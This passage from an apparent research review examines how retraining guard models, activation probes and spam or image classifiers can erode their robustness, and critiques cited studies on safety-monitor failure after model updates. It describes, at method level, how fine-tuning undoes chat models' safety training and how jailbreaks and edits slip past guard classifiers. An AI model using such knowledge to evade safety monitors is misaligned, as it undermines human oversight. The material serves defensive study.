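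Hossain and colleagues find the 32 directions by combining the variation within each class with many enlarged copies of the difference between the class averages, then taking the directions of greatest variation. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts should dominate the first direction, but many of the others may reflect ordinary differences in topic and wording.

The weights $\hat F_\ell$ are computed as the average squared size of the hidden state along each direction, scaled to average 1. They are larger for directions with strong signals, whether or not those signals affect the verdict. They are named after Fisher information, which instead measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change.

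The penalty strength $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and is meant to rise when the task and penalty gradients conflict, but the smoothing rule limits each adjustment to 2.5%, with one adjustment every 20 steps. Training on 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32 takes about 190 steps, so $\lambda$ could reach at most about 0.125. Any benefit in this experiment therefore comes almost entirely from an ordinary penalty of nearly fixed strength.

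With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 harmful prompts. The share of WildGuard's outputs judged harmful fell to 3.6%, below the original model's 9.2%. The penalty may well protect the guard models' ability to recognise harm. But if Granite Guardian's first run failed numerically, the penalty may have helped by keeping training stable, and a smaller step size might have done the same. If the 20 test prompts overlap with the 38 distinct harmful prompts used in the penalty, the recovery will look better than it would on new prompts.

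### Guard models trained on new moderation data

An operator updating a guard model would normally train it on newly labelled harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves the task and output format unchanged. The guard model did not collapse in either of the two studies of this kind of update.

Yang and colleagues built a guard model from GPT-2, with 137 million weights, that flags unusual prompts as possible new jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past safety measures). They then updated it with LoRA on the prompts it flagged. The guard model's median F1 score on the original kind of data varied by only 0.4 points during the updates and was 85% after the last one. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) LlamaGuard, updated on the same attacks, finished at 80%.

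Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion weights that the security company Sangfor updated six times. Each update started from the deployed weights and used about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples covered the same topic as the harmful ones, so the model couldn't do well by flagging every mention of it. They report that the model learned to detect six new kinds of threat and kept its general screening ability.

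These results suggest that Granite Guardian's collapse is more likely due to Alpaca or a failed run than typical of routine updates. However, they cover only accuracy on ordinary test prompts. A guard model could keep its F1 score while becoming easier to fool with reworded versions of old prompts, much as image classifiers became easier to fool after retraining on clean data.

### Chat models that lose their safety training

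The guard model study builds on research showing that chat models can comply with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset, then gave them 440 harmful requests. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. The guard model study used only 20 prompts, so its smaller changes could easily be noise.

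Fraser and colleagues also kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model wrote itself. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, so most of the harm came from the content or style of the new answers rather than the training procedure. Familiar data also did less damage in Shafahi and colleagues' image experiments. The same control would be useful for guard models. For example, an operator could fine-tune Granite Guardian on its own verdicts about the Alpaca prompts. If it still collapsed, a change of output format could not be the cause.

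Small additions to the training data can also help. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) report that adding safety examples equal to 0.05% of the training data cut harmful outputs by up to 41%.

The choice of initial safety data also matters. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 2 models that had no safety training to refuse harmful requests. They used either the safety examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of the data used for later fine-tuning, the least similar examples, or a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of harmful outputs after this fine-tuning for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

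| Model | Later training data | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate of harmful outputs in all four rows, and again with only 1,000 safety examples. But the effect is modest. In the first row, the 7B model's harmful outputs rose from about 7% to at least 39.7% whichever safety data it had. Part of the largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model on SAMSum, also existed before fine-tuning. Averaged over the later tasks, models with the most similar safety data gave harmful outputs 16.7% of the time beforehand, against 10.3% for those with the least similar.

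This seems to contradict the evidence from text classifiers, where similar new data probably does less damage. The reason may be that similar data is harmful mainly when it comes with a different correct response. Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse certain requests, while Alpaca teaches it to answer everything. If the two sets of requests look alike, training on Alpaca pushes the model to answer the kind of request it had learned to refuse. New spam that resembles old spam has the same label, so training a spam filter on it should reinforce what the filter already learned. Hsiung and colleagues did not test this explanation.

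These studies of chat models mostly used plainly worded harmful requests, so they measured whether the model still behaves as trained, which is closer to a classifier's clean accuracy than to its accuracy under attack. They show that harmless data can undo earlier training, but not how much easier a retrained spam filter will be to fool.

### A fixed classifier on a changed model

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of Qwen language models. They then changed the embeddings without updating the classifier. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence.

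Sahoo and colleagues conclude that small, routine model updates can silently break safety classifiers. But they didn't update a model. They simulated updates, mainly by adding random noise to the embeddings, and the noise was far larger than they state. They describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1°. In fact, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each of 896 coordinates, and the embeddings have length 1. The noise in all the coordinates adds up to a length of

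$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about $\arctan(0.60)\approx 31^\circ$. Turning the embedding by only 1° would take noise of about 0.0006 per coordinate, roughly a thirtieth of the amount used.

The reported collapse is also sharper than such noise should cause. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise below 0.01 lowered ROC-AUC by less than 5% but that noise above 0.02 left the classifier close to guessing. Doubling the noise quadruples its variance, so if scores within each class follow a bell curve, a classifier whose ROC-AUC drops from 85% to 80% at 0.01 should still reach about 72% at 0.02.

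Their theoretical explanation has a similar problem. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at noise of 0.02 and treat anything below about 3 as unreliable. But this ratio compares squared sizes, so a typical score would be about 1.7 times the noise's standard deviation, and the noise would flip only about 5% of such scores. The 5% estimate leaves out a step in which the classifier rescales each coordinate, which could amplify the noise, so the true share may be higher.

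Sahoo and colleagues also shifted every embedding in the same fixed direction and again report performance near chance. This result is hard to reconcile with their formula. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, so their order and the ROC-AUC stay the same. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards should change the order only slightly.

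The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 1° change, or an ordinary model update, makes a safety classifier fail. It gives better evidence that a classifier can stay confident when it is wrong, because noise can push a score to the wrong side of the boundary without bringing it any closer to the boundary. An operator who monitors only average confidence could miss a serious failure.

### What happens after real updates

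Real updates can rotate hidden states just as far without much loss in classifier performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests from the hidden states of four base models. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat version and a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. Training the reasoning models had rotated the hidden states for individual prompts by 16° to 38°, as calculated from the cosine similarities he reports. Yet ROC-AUC on the main test set changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 points across all the successors.

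The likely reason is that real updates move different prompts in related ways, while Sahoo and colleagues' random noise moved each one independently. Movement parallel to a linear classifier's boundary also doesn't change its output.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated two chat models and tested classifiers for harmfulness, private information and two other properties without retraining them. Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely rarely mattered. After fine-tuning with adapters, however, ROC-AUC fell by at least five points in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. Classifiers for private information were affected most. In a smaller set of 42 tests, training a new classifier on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was usually still present but in a form the old classifier could not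 detect.

The two studies' results may differ partly because of which layers and tokens their classifiers read. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on his training data and averaged over the last eight tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and only the last token.

A classifier's behavior can change substantially even when its ROC-AUC is stable, because ROC-AUC measures only the order of the scores. An operator also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model. In 11 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half, although ROC-AUC never moved by more than 0.6 points.

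Moving from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version raised the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, the largest rise. In another test, updating from one chat version of Mistral 7B to the next cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. Choosing a new threshold from the updated model's scores on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% in all nine tests of this fix.

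Shire and Kim's results also cast doubt on CKA, which Hossain and colleagues recommend as a warning sign for guard models. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, CKA stayed at 0.99 or above in every layer measured, but false alarms roughly tripled.

None of these three studies tested whether reworded prompts could fool the classifiers after an update, but a shift in scores would affect such a test. If an update raises every score but the threshold stays the same, harmful prompts score further above it, and an attacker has to lower their scores by more. The attack success rate could then fall even though the classifier had only become more likely to block any prompt, harmful or not. An operator should therefore adjust the threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same before comparing robustness across an update.

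## Retraining against a new attack can weaken defences against old ones

Operators often retrain a text classifier because someone has found a new way past it. At Sangfor, staff used to handle three or four new threats a month, each taking a few days to a couple of weeks, according to Ming and colleagues. Since April 2026 an automated system has done most of this work, handling 14 of 15 new threats in two months, usually within a day. Some threats involved new topics, and others disguised familiar requests in new ways, such as by rewriting them in classical Chinese.

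A new disguise changes the training data even if the topics and labels stay the same. In the training objective, $D$ is unchanged but the set of allowed edits $A(x)$ is different. If the operator trains only on the new edits, the loss doesn't penalise the filter for losing its resistance to the old ones.

Suppose a spam filter resists synonym swaps, and spammers start misspelling "free" as "fr3e". Training on the misspelled messages teaches the filter to rely more on surrounding words, such as "bonus" and "claim". The filter now catches "fr3e", but an attacker who swaps "bonus" and "claim" for synonyms may evade it more easily than before.

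Training only on adversarial examples can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. *VAULT* (2025) warns of this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### An image classifier trained on one attack after another

The clearest measurements come from image models. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study what they call continual robust training, in which a developer adversarially trains a model against known attacks, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever a new attack appears.

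In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 against an attack that limits the total change to a picture's pixels. They then fine-tuned it for ten passes on each of three further attacks. The distortion attack shifts parts of the picture slightly, the per-pixel attack limits the change to each pixel, and the recolouring attack alters the colours. The pictures and labels stayed the same, and the researchers generated new attacks against each saved version of the network, so a drop in accuracy under an old attack is robustness forgetting.

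The table shows accuracy under the first two attacks after each stage. One version of the network trained only on the newest attack, and a second did the same but added a penalty, described below. A third trained on a mixture of all the attacks known so far, weighted towards those it handled worst.

| Attack tested | Latest attack added to training | Newest attack only | Newest attack only, with penalty | Mixture of known attacks |
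|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | Total change | 69.70% | 69.84% | 69.70% |
| Total change | Distortion | 45.45% | 62.22% | 57.88% |
| Total change | Per-pixel | 70.53% | 69.15% | 67.30% |
| Total change | Recolouring | 66.47% | 61.58% | 68.76% |
| Distortion | Total change | 2.08% | 48.23% | 2.08% |
| Distortion | Distortion | 54.50% | 61.50% | 54.27% |
| Distortion | Per-pixel | 11.17% | 47.33% | 48.07% |
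| Distortion | Recolouring | 3.93% | 25.77% | 44.81% |

Training only on the distortion attack cut accuracy under the total-change attack by 24 percentage points. Part of this drop came from clean accuracy falling from 91.17% to 80.89%, but the attack success rate also rose from 24% to 44%.

The per-pixel update then brought accuracy under the total-change attack back up to 70.53%, probably because both attacks make small changes to pixel values, so training against one helps with the other. But it also cut accuracy under the distortion attack from 54.50% to 11.17%, a larger loss than the one it reversed. An operator who tested only the first and newest attacks at this point would have seen no problem.

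Dai and colleagues tested whether a network loses an old defence because it cannot resist both attacks at once. They ran the attacks in a different order, starting with the per-pixel attack. Fine-tuning on distortion alone cut accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 51.44% to 31.14%, but fine-tuning on both attacks kept it at 44% to 45%. The network could therefore resist both, and most of the loss was forgetting. One of the three networks trained from scratch on both attacks reached only 30.05%, although Dai and colleagues say these networks kept at least 40%. The fine-tuned networks are still enough to support the conclusion.

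### How far each attack moves the outputs

The penalty comes from a theorem about the gap between a model's losses under two attacks. Write $z_\theta(x)$ for the model's raw scores for each label, before it converts them to probabilities. For attack $k$, let $\Delta_k(x)$ be the greatest distance that any of its allowed edits can move those scores:

$$\Delta_k(x)=\max_{x'\in A_k(x)}\big\|z_\theta(x')-z_\theta(x)\big\|$$

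Let $R_1$ be the average worst-case loss under the more damaging attack and $R_2$ the loss under the other. For $n$ randomly drawn inputs, with probability at least $1-\rho$:

$$R_1(\theta)-R_2(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{K}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

$K$ is the most that the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The proof compares the worst edit of an input under each attack. The first edit's scores lie within $\Delta_1$ of the original scores and the second's lie within $\Delta_2$, so the two edits' scores are at most $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$ apart and their losses differ by at most $K(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)$. The last term allows for the error in estimating an average from $n$ inputs.

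For example, suppose that $K=1$ and that synonym swaps can move a spam filter's scores by 0.4 on average and misspellings by 1.5. Apart from sampling error, the two losses can differ by at most $0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9$. If training cuts the movement under misspellings to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.9.

A small gap does not guarantee a robust model. A filter that gave every message the same scores would have no gap but would be useless. The theorem also describes a single snapshot, so, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it does not limit how much robustness a model loses between snapshots.

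They therefore add the distance to the usual adversarial loss instead of minimising it alone:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=R_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_{\text{new}}(x_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training inputs and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. When the model trains only on the newest attack, the penalty restricts movement only under that attack. The theorem's bound also includes movement under the old attack, which the penalty can reduce only indirectly.

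With the penalty, the network lost about 8 points of accuracy under the total-change attack after the distortion update, instead of 24. After the per-pixel update, it lost 14 points under the distortion attack instead of 43. But the penalty was also part of this network's initial training, where it raised accuracy under the distortion attack from 2% to 48% before the network had trained on any distorted pictures. The network therefore had less left to learn in the distortion update, and that alone could explain part of the smaller loss.

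Dai and colleagues also tried using the penalty only during fine-tuning, on 144 pairs of attacks and a set of larger photographs. Accuracy under the worse of the two attacks generally improved, by up to about eight points. Accuracy under the old attack showed no clear trend, but usually fell when the new attack was the per-pixel one. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

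Training on a mixture of known attacks looks more dependable than using only the penalty. At the end of the main experiment, the network trained on the mixture had 44.81% accuracy under the distortion attack, compared with 25.77% for the network trained with only the penalty. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 58.50%.

All these experiments used images. The theorem also holds for text, because it makes no assumption about the kind of edit. But the penalty would be harder to compute for text, because finding the worst word swap requires a search, whereas a single gradient step roughly estimates the worst edit to an image.

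### Inputs that become attackable while the average improves

In *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues count the losses that a rising average can hide. They call an input a robustness negative flip if the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. Over $m$ test inputs, the rate is:

$$\text{negative flip rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\theta}(x'_j)=y_j\ \text{ and }\ \hat y_{\theta'}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

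Here $\hat y_\theta$ is the old model's predicted label and $\hat y_{\theta'}$ is the new model's. The strongest edit the attack finds is $x'_j$ against the old model and $x''_j$ against the new one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

If a classifier correctly labels 700 of 1,000 messages under attack before an update and 750 afterwards, its accuracy under attack has risen by five points. But if it now mislabels 60 of the original 700, then only 640 are still correct and the other 110 are newly correct. The negative flip rate, the share of all messages that went from correct to incorrect, is 6%. This rate is a useful check before release because overall accuracy doesn't show those losses.

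Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers, all trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Whenever they replaced one with a more robust one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test images lost their protection against attack. In the worst case, accuracy under attack still rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, because 144 of the 2,000 test images gained protection while 126 lost it.

These updates replaced the model with a separately trained one, often with a different architecture, and none was made in response to a new attack. The study does not measure how many flips a new random seed alone would cause, so it is unclear how many are due to the change of model.

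To reduce flips, the researchers add a constraint. Training still minimises the adversarial loss over all the data, but the loss on inputs where the old model was robust must stay below a small limit. In practice, they replace the constraint with a penalty and fine-tune the more robust model on:

$$\sum_i\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\Big[\gamma L\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big\|z_\theta(x')-z_{\text{src}}(x')\big\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x')=y_i\big]\big\|z_\theta(x')-z_{\text{old}}(x')\big\|^2\Big]$$

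The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The $\gamma$ term is the usual adversarial loss. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new model's scores close to those of the more robust model that fine-tuning starts from. The $\beta$ term keeps them close to the old model's scores, but only where the old model classifies the attacked input correctly, so the new model does not copy the old one's mistakes.

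The benefit is small. Over the ten CIFAR-10 updates with the most flips, the average rate fell from 4.93% to 4.75%, and it rose in three of the ten. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell in all four updates, from an average of 2.4% to 1.9%. Accuracy under attack barely changed on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet. (These averages are calculated from the individual updates.)

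When the researchers made the four ImageNet updates one after another, each update caused flips on between 1.6% and 2.0% of images relative to the model just before it. If every update affected different images, as many as 7.2% could have lost protection at some point.

An older method in the same comparison fine-tunes on clean images and keeps the new model's clean outputs close to the old model's, with extra weight on images the old model classified correctly. In one update, it raised clean accuracy from 87.1% to 94.7% but cut accuracy under attack from 59.4% to 16.0%. Keeping clean predictions stable therefore does not preserve robustness. The result also weakens the case that retraining on familiar clean data is safe. Shafahi and colleagues' network lost less than a point when retrained that way, so the training procedure must matter as well as the data.

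### Defences against one text attack often miss another

Defending a text model against one kind of attack can also fail to protect it against another. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the Charmer attack and found that classifiers adversarially trained against word-level attacks were slightly easier to fool with character changes than classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

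In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared a wider range of attacks on models that give a text a score instead of a label. These models include rerankers, which sort search results by how well they answer a query. Some of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises.

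The table shows results for rerankers built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The editing attacks could take up to 512 steps and usually succeeded, so the average number of steps measures robustness better than the success rate. More steps and lower success rates indicate a more robust reranker.

| Adversarial training | Steps needed, simple character and word edits | Steps needed, gradient-guided token swaps | Success rate, inserted sentences |
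|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted sentences | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on edits made the reranker much harder to fool with edits but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. But in reward models, which score chatbot answers, training on inserted sentences also gave some protection against edits.

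The combined training, which also perturbed the embeddings, protected the reranker against both kinds of attack. As in the image experiments, the model can defend against both if it is trained on both.

Tamber and colleagues trained each model separately, so their results don't demonstrate forgetting. They show that defences fail to transfer between attacks, much as they fail to transfer between data sets. This still matters for retraining, because an operator who responds to inserted sentences by training only on them cannot expect that training to maintain the filter's resistance to edits.

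### Retraining a spam filter on detected attacks

elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, come closer to the operator's situation. Their system uses a separate detector to pick out adversarial emails and then retrains the spam filter on them. The filter is a small recurrent network trained on Enron emails, with 98% clean accuracy, and the adversarial emails come from TextFooler.

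The researchers retrained the filter in three sessions, using either plain fine-tuning or elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

| Training method | Mixed test set, before retraining | Mixed test set, after three sessions | Original clean training emails, lowest accuracy during retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.7% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
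| Elastic weight consolidation | 69.7% | 88.0% | About 99.5% |

The abstract reports the rise from 69% to over 88% as accuracy under attack, but the test set mixes altered and unaltered emails. If half were unaltered and the filter classified 98% of those correctly, its accuracy on the altered ones would have started at about 41%.

elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the two methods insignificant because their confidence intervals mostly overlap. Their own figures contradict this. Over five runs, the 95% intervals after the last session are about 94.8% to 97.9% for plain fine-tuning and 86.5% to 89.5% for elastic weight consolidation. The penalty preserved nearly two more points of clean accuracy on old emails but cost eight points on the mixed set.

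The experiment does not show whether retraining weakened an older defence. TextFooler was the only attack, the filter had no earlier adversarial training, and the check for forgetting used only clean emails. The researchers report no fresh TextFooler attack on the retrained filter, so part of the gain may come from testing on stored attacks. To test for a lost defence, they could have trained the filter against character changes, retrained it on TextFooler emails, and then run both attacks afresh on the retrained filter.

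Yang and colleagues, however, updated one guard model on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn, without resetting it between them, and found that it still blocked the kinds it had already learned. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection of prompts, so the result doesn't cover new variants of them.

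## Methods that preserve robustness through retraining

Retraining on clean data erodes robustness because the training loss no longer penalises the classifier for being easy to attack. Operators can restore that penalty by putting adversarial examples back into the training data. Other methods limit how the weights change, preserve the features the model computes, or move part of the defence outside the classifier. Researchers have rarely tested these methods on adversarially trained text classifiers that are later retrained on new clean data, so much of the evidence comes from image models or from text classifiers trained only once.

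### Adding attacked text to each update

The most direct method is to repeat adversarial training at every update, with fresh attacks on both old and new messages. Replay is cheaper. The operator keeps a store $B$ of old adversarial examples and adds their loss to the loss on clean new data:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{|B|}\sum_{(x',y)\in B}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

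$\kappa$ sets how much the old examples count. In the two-feature spam filter, three clean steps on a new message were enough to let an attacked old message through. Suppose $\kappa=1$ and each step also trains on that attacked message, which has features (0.5, −1).

| Steps with replay | Weights | New message, clean margin | Old message, attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
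| 1 | (2.20, 0.29) | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (2.39, 0.36) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 3 | (2.57, 0.41) | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The attacked margin ends at 0.88 instead of −0.11. The two messages push the weight on "free" in opposite directions, so that weight rises by 0.21 instead of 0.96, and both push up the weight on the money feature. However, the filter learns more slowly, and the new message's margin reaches only 0.67 instead of 1.37.

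Replay does not make the new message robust. If an attacker removes "free" from it, its margin is −0.15 after the three steps, slightly worse than the 0 it had before the update. To protect new messages, the operator has to attack them during training too.

Stored examples also become outdated as the weights change. Suppose the filter has a third feature, the word "bonus", with a weight of 0.10, and an old message contains both "free" and "bonus". The attacker can remove only one of them. Removing "free" lowers the margin more, to 0.90, so the operator stores that version. One training step on it raises its margin to 1.55. But the stored version still contains "bonus", so the step also raises the weight on that word from 0.10 to 0.39. The attacker now removes "bonus" instead, which leaves a margin of 0.59, so the best available attack is stronger than it was before the training step.

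Regenerating the attack would reveal the new weakness, but it requires searching for word changes repeatedly during training. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, that took about twenty times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Disturbing the embeddings is faster. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that four methods of this kind took 1.6 to 3.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on BERT. But they gave weak protection, raising accuracy under TextFooler on short film reviews from 6.3% to between 8.3% and 12.6%.

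Storing more adversarial examples does not fully make up for their being out of date. Wang and colleagues added one to four adversarial versions of every training review and fine-tuned BERT on the expanded dataset. Robustness improved at first, then levelled off at three or four versions per review.

Even replaying unaltered old text can help, though. Liu and colleagues trained models on six text tasks in sequence, storing 2% of each task's training examples, or 40 texts, and mixing them into later training. By the end of the sequence, scores under attack on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 1.81 points, compared with 7.52 points without replay. These models had no adversarial training, so replay preserved only the modest resistance that ordinary training gives.

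The best evidence for repeated adversarial training is still Dai and colleagues' image experiment, where training on all known attacks preserved more resistance than training on the newest attack alone. Turbal and colleagues also used adversarial examples at every stage, but their BERT model had gained no robustness that later stages could preserve.

### Penalising changes to important weights

An operator who cannot keep old messages, perhaps for privacy reasons, can restrict the weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which elShehaby and colleagues used on their spam filter, does this by minimising:

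$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

$\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update. Its importance $F_i$ is the squared derivative of the old loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the old examples. The operator computes these importances once and can then delete the old data.

In Liu and colleagues' text experiment, scores under attack on earlier tasks fell slightly more with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) than without it. Clean scores fell by the same amount either way, so EWC's penalty on weight changes may have been too weak.

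There are also two reasons to expect EWC to protect robustness poorly. First, importances are usually computed from clean examples, and a filter that classifies those confidently has a small slope on them, which makes the importances low. In the spam example, the weight on "free" has an importance of 0.054 when computed from the clean old message and 0.096 when computed from the attacked version. Computing the importances from attacked text would therefore protect that weight more strongly, although Liu and colleagues did not try this. Second, the penalty resists lowering the weight on "free", which would make the filter more robust, just as strongly as it resists raising it.

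Ru and colleagues found another problem in their image experiments. Their defence also adds a term to the training loss, and the two terms can pull the weights in conflicting directions.

### Keeping updates away from sensitive directions

Gradient projection works on one layer at a time. Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the input that a layer receives for one old example. An update $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights $W$ changes the layer's output by $X\Delta W$. If that product is zero in every layer, the network's outputs on the old examples do not change.

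Requiring an exact zero would usually leave no room to learn. A method called Gradient Projection Memory therefore finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in $X$ and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$. Before each step, it removes the part of the gradient $G$ that lies along them:

$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-VV^{\top}G$$

This protects clean outputs but may not protect robustness, as the spam filter shows. Suppose the operator makes every update orthogonal to the clean old message, (0.5, 1). After three steps on the new message, the old message's clean margin is still exactly 1.20, but its attacked margin has dropped from 0.80 to 0.43. The updates lowered the weight on the money feature and raised the weight on "free" by amounts that cancel as long as "free" is present.

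Ru and colleagues add a second set of directions, which describe how each layer's inputs change when the picture changes slightly. Updates that avoid both sets leave the outputs on old pictures, and their sensitivity to small edits, roughly unchanged. A filter with only two weights could not learn at all if the old message's clean margin and the weight on "free" were both held fixed. A deep network has far more directions available, but each new task uses up some of them.

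In their ten-task experiments, Ru and colleagues defended the models with a penalty that stops the loss from changing sharply when pixels change. One sequence used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task, and another used ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives average accuracy over all ten tasks after training on the last one. GEM, a replay method, stores old pictures and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them.

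| Method | Digits, clean | Digits, under AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| EWC | 84.9% | 39.4% | 12.6% |
| GEM | 96.4% | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Projection, outputs only | 97.2% | 70.4% | 34.4% |
| Projection, outputs and sensitivity | 97.6% | 81.6% | 36.6% |

On the digits, the second set of directions added 11 points under attack at almost the same clean accuracy, so the improvement was in robustness. On CIFAR-100 it added only two points under attack, and Ru and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from 53.7% to 48.0%. They suggest that the extra restrictions left less room to learn. Those clean figures are doubtful, because the same table gives 67.2% for the full method under a simple one-step attack. An attack should not raise accuracy by 19 points, so the two columns may be swapped.

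Testing GEM only with projected gradient descent would have made replay look successful. It scored 75.5% on the digits under that attack but only 12.1% under AutoAttack.

The method would also be awkward to use on a spam filter. Each task in these experiments had its own first layer, because fixing a shared first layer badly reduced the network's ability to learn new tasks. At test time, someone has to specify which task each picture belongs to. A spam filter with separate layers for January and June would need a way to choose between them for each incoming message.

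### Preserving features from pretraining

Limiting changes to a model's weights only indirectly controls what the model computes. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* therefore introduces Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), a method that preserves features instead of weights. The paper argues that pretraining gives a language model general and fairly robust features, and that adversarial fine-tuning destroys some of them.

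RIFT keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each training text $x_i$, it finds an altered version $\hat x_i$ that changes the classifier's prediction as much as possible. It then minimises

$$-\log q(y_i|x_i)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot|\hat x_i)\big)-\alpha\log\frac{e^{s(\hat u_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(\hat u_i,\,t_j)}}$$

averaged over the texts. The first term rewards the correct label, with $q$ standing for the classifier's predicted probabilities. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and altered texts, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Together they make up ordinary adversarial training.

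The third term is new. In it, $\hat u_i$ denotes the current model's features for the altered text, $t_i$ denotes the frozen model's features for the original, and $s$ measures how well they match. The term is small only when the current model's features for an altered text match the frozen features of its original better than those of other texts in the batch. All the texts in a batch have the same label, so the term does not discourage the classifier from separating the classes. Mixing labels within a batch lowered accuracy under attack by about a point.

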